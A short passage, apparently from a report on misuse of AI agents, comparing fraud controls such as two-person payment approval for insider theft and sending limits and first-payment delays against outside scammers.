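The last column depends a lot on whether the misuser works inside the firm. The bookkeeper who wanted to steal from his employer had a 70% chance of success with an altered agent that could make payments. Having the agent ask him to approve the transfer leaves that chance unchanged, because he will say yes. The chance falls to 7% if the bank instead asks a colleague who catches nine in ten false payments. NIST's catalogue recommends this kind of two-person control partly because of dishonest insiders. The control works equally well whether the thief uses an agent or fills in the form by hand.

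A criminal who runs the agent at home and writes to strangers has no employer to set his permissions. Mail providers can limit how many messages each account sends, but he can open more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well providers check who opens them. The victim's bank has a harder task, because the real customer makes the payment, believes the criminal's story and will confirm the payment if asked. Delaying the first payment to any new payee by a day gives the customer time to talk to somebody else, but it also delays every legitimate first payment.
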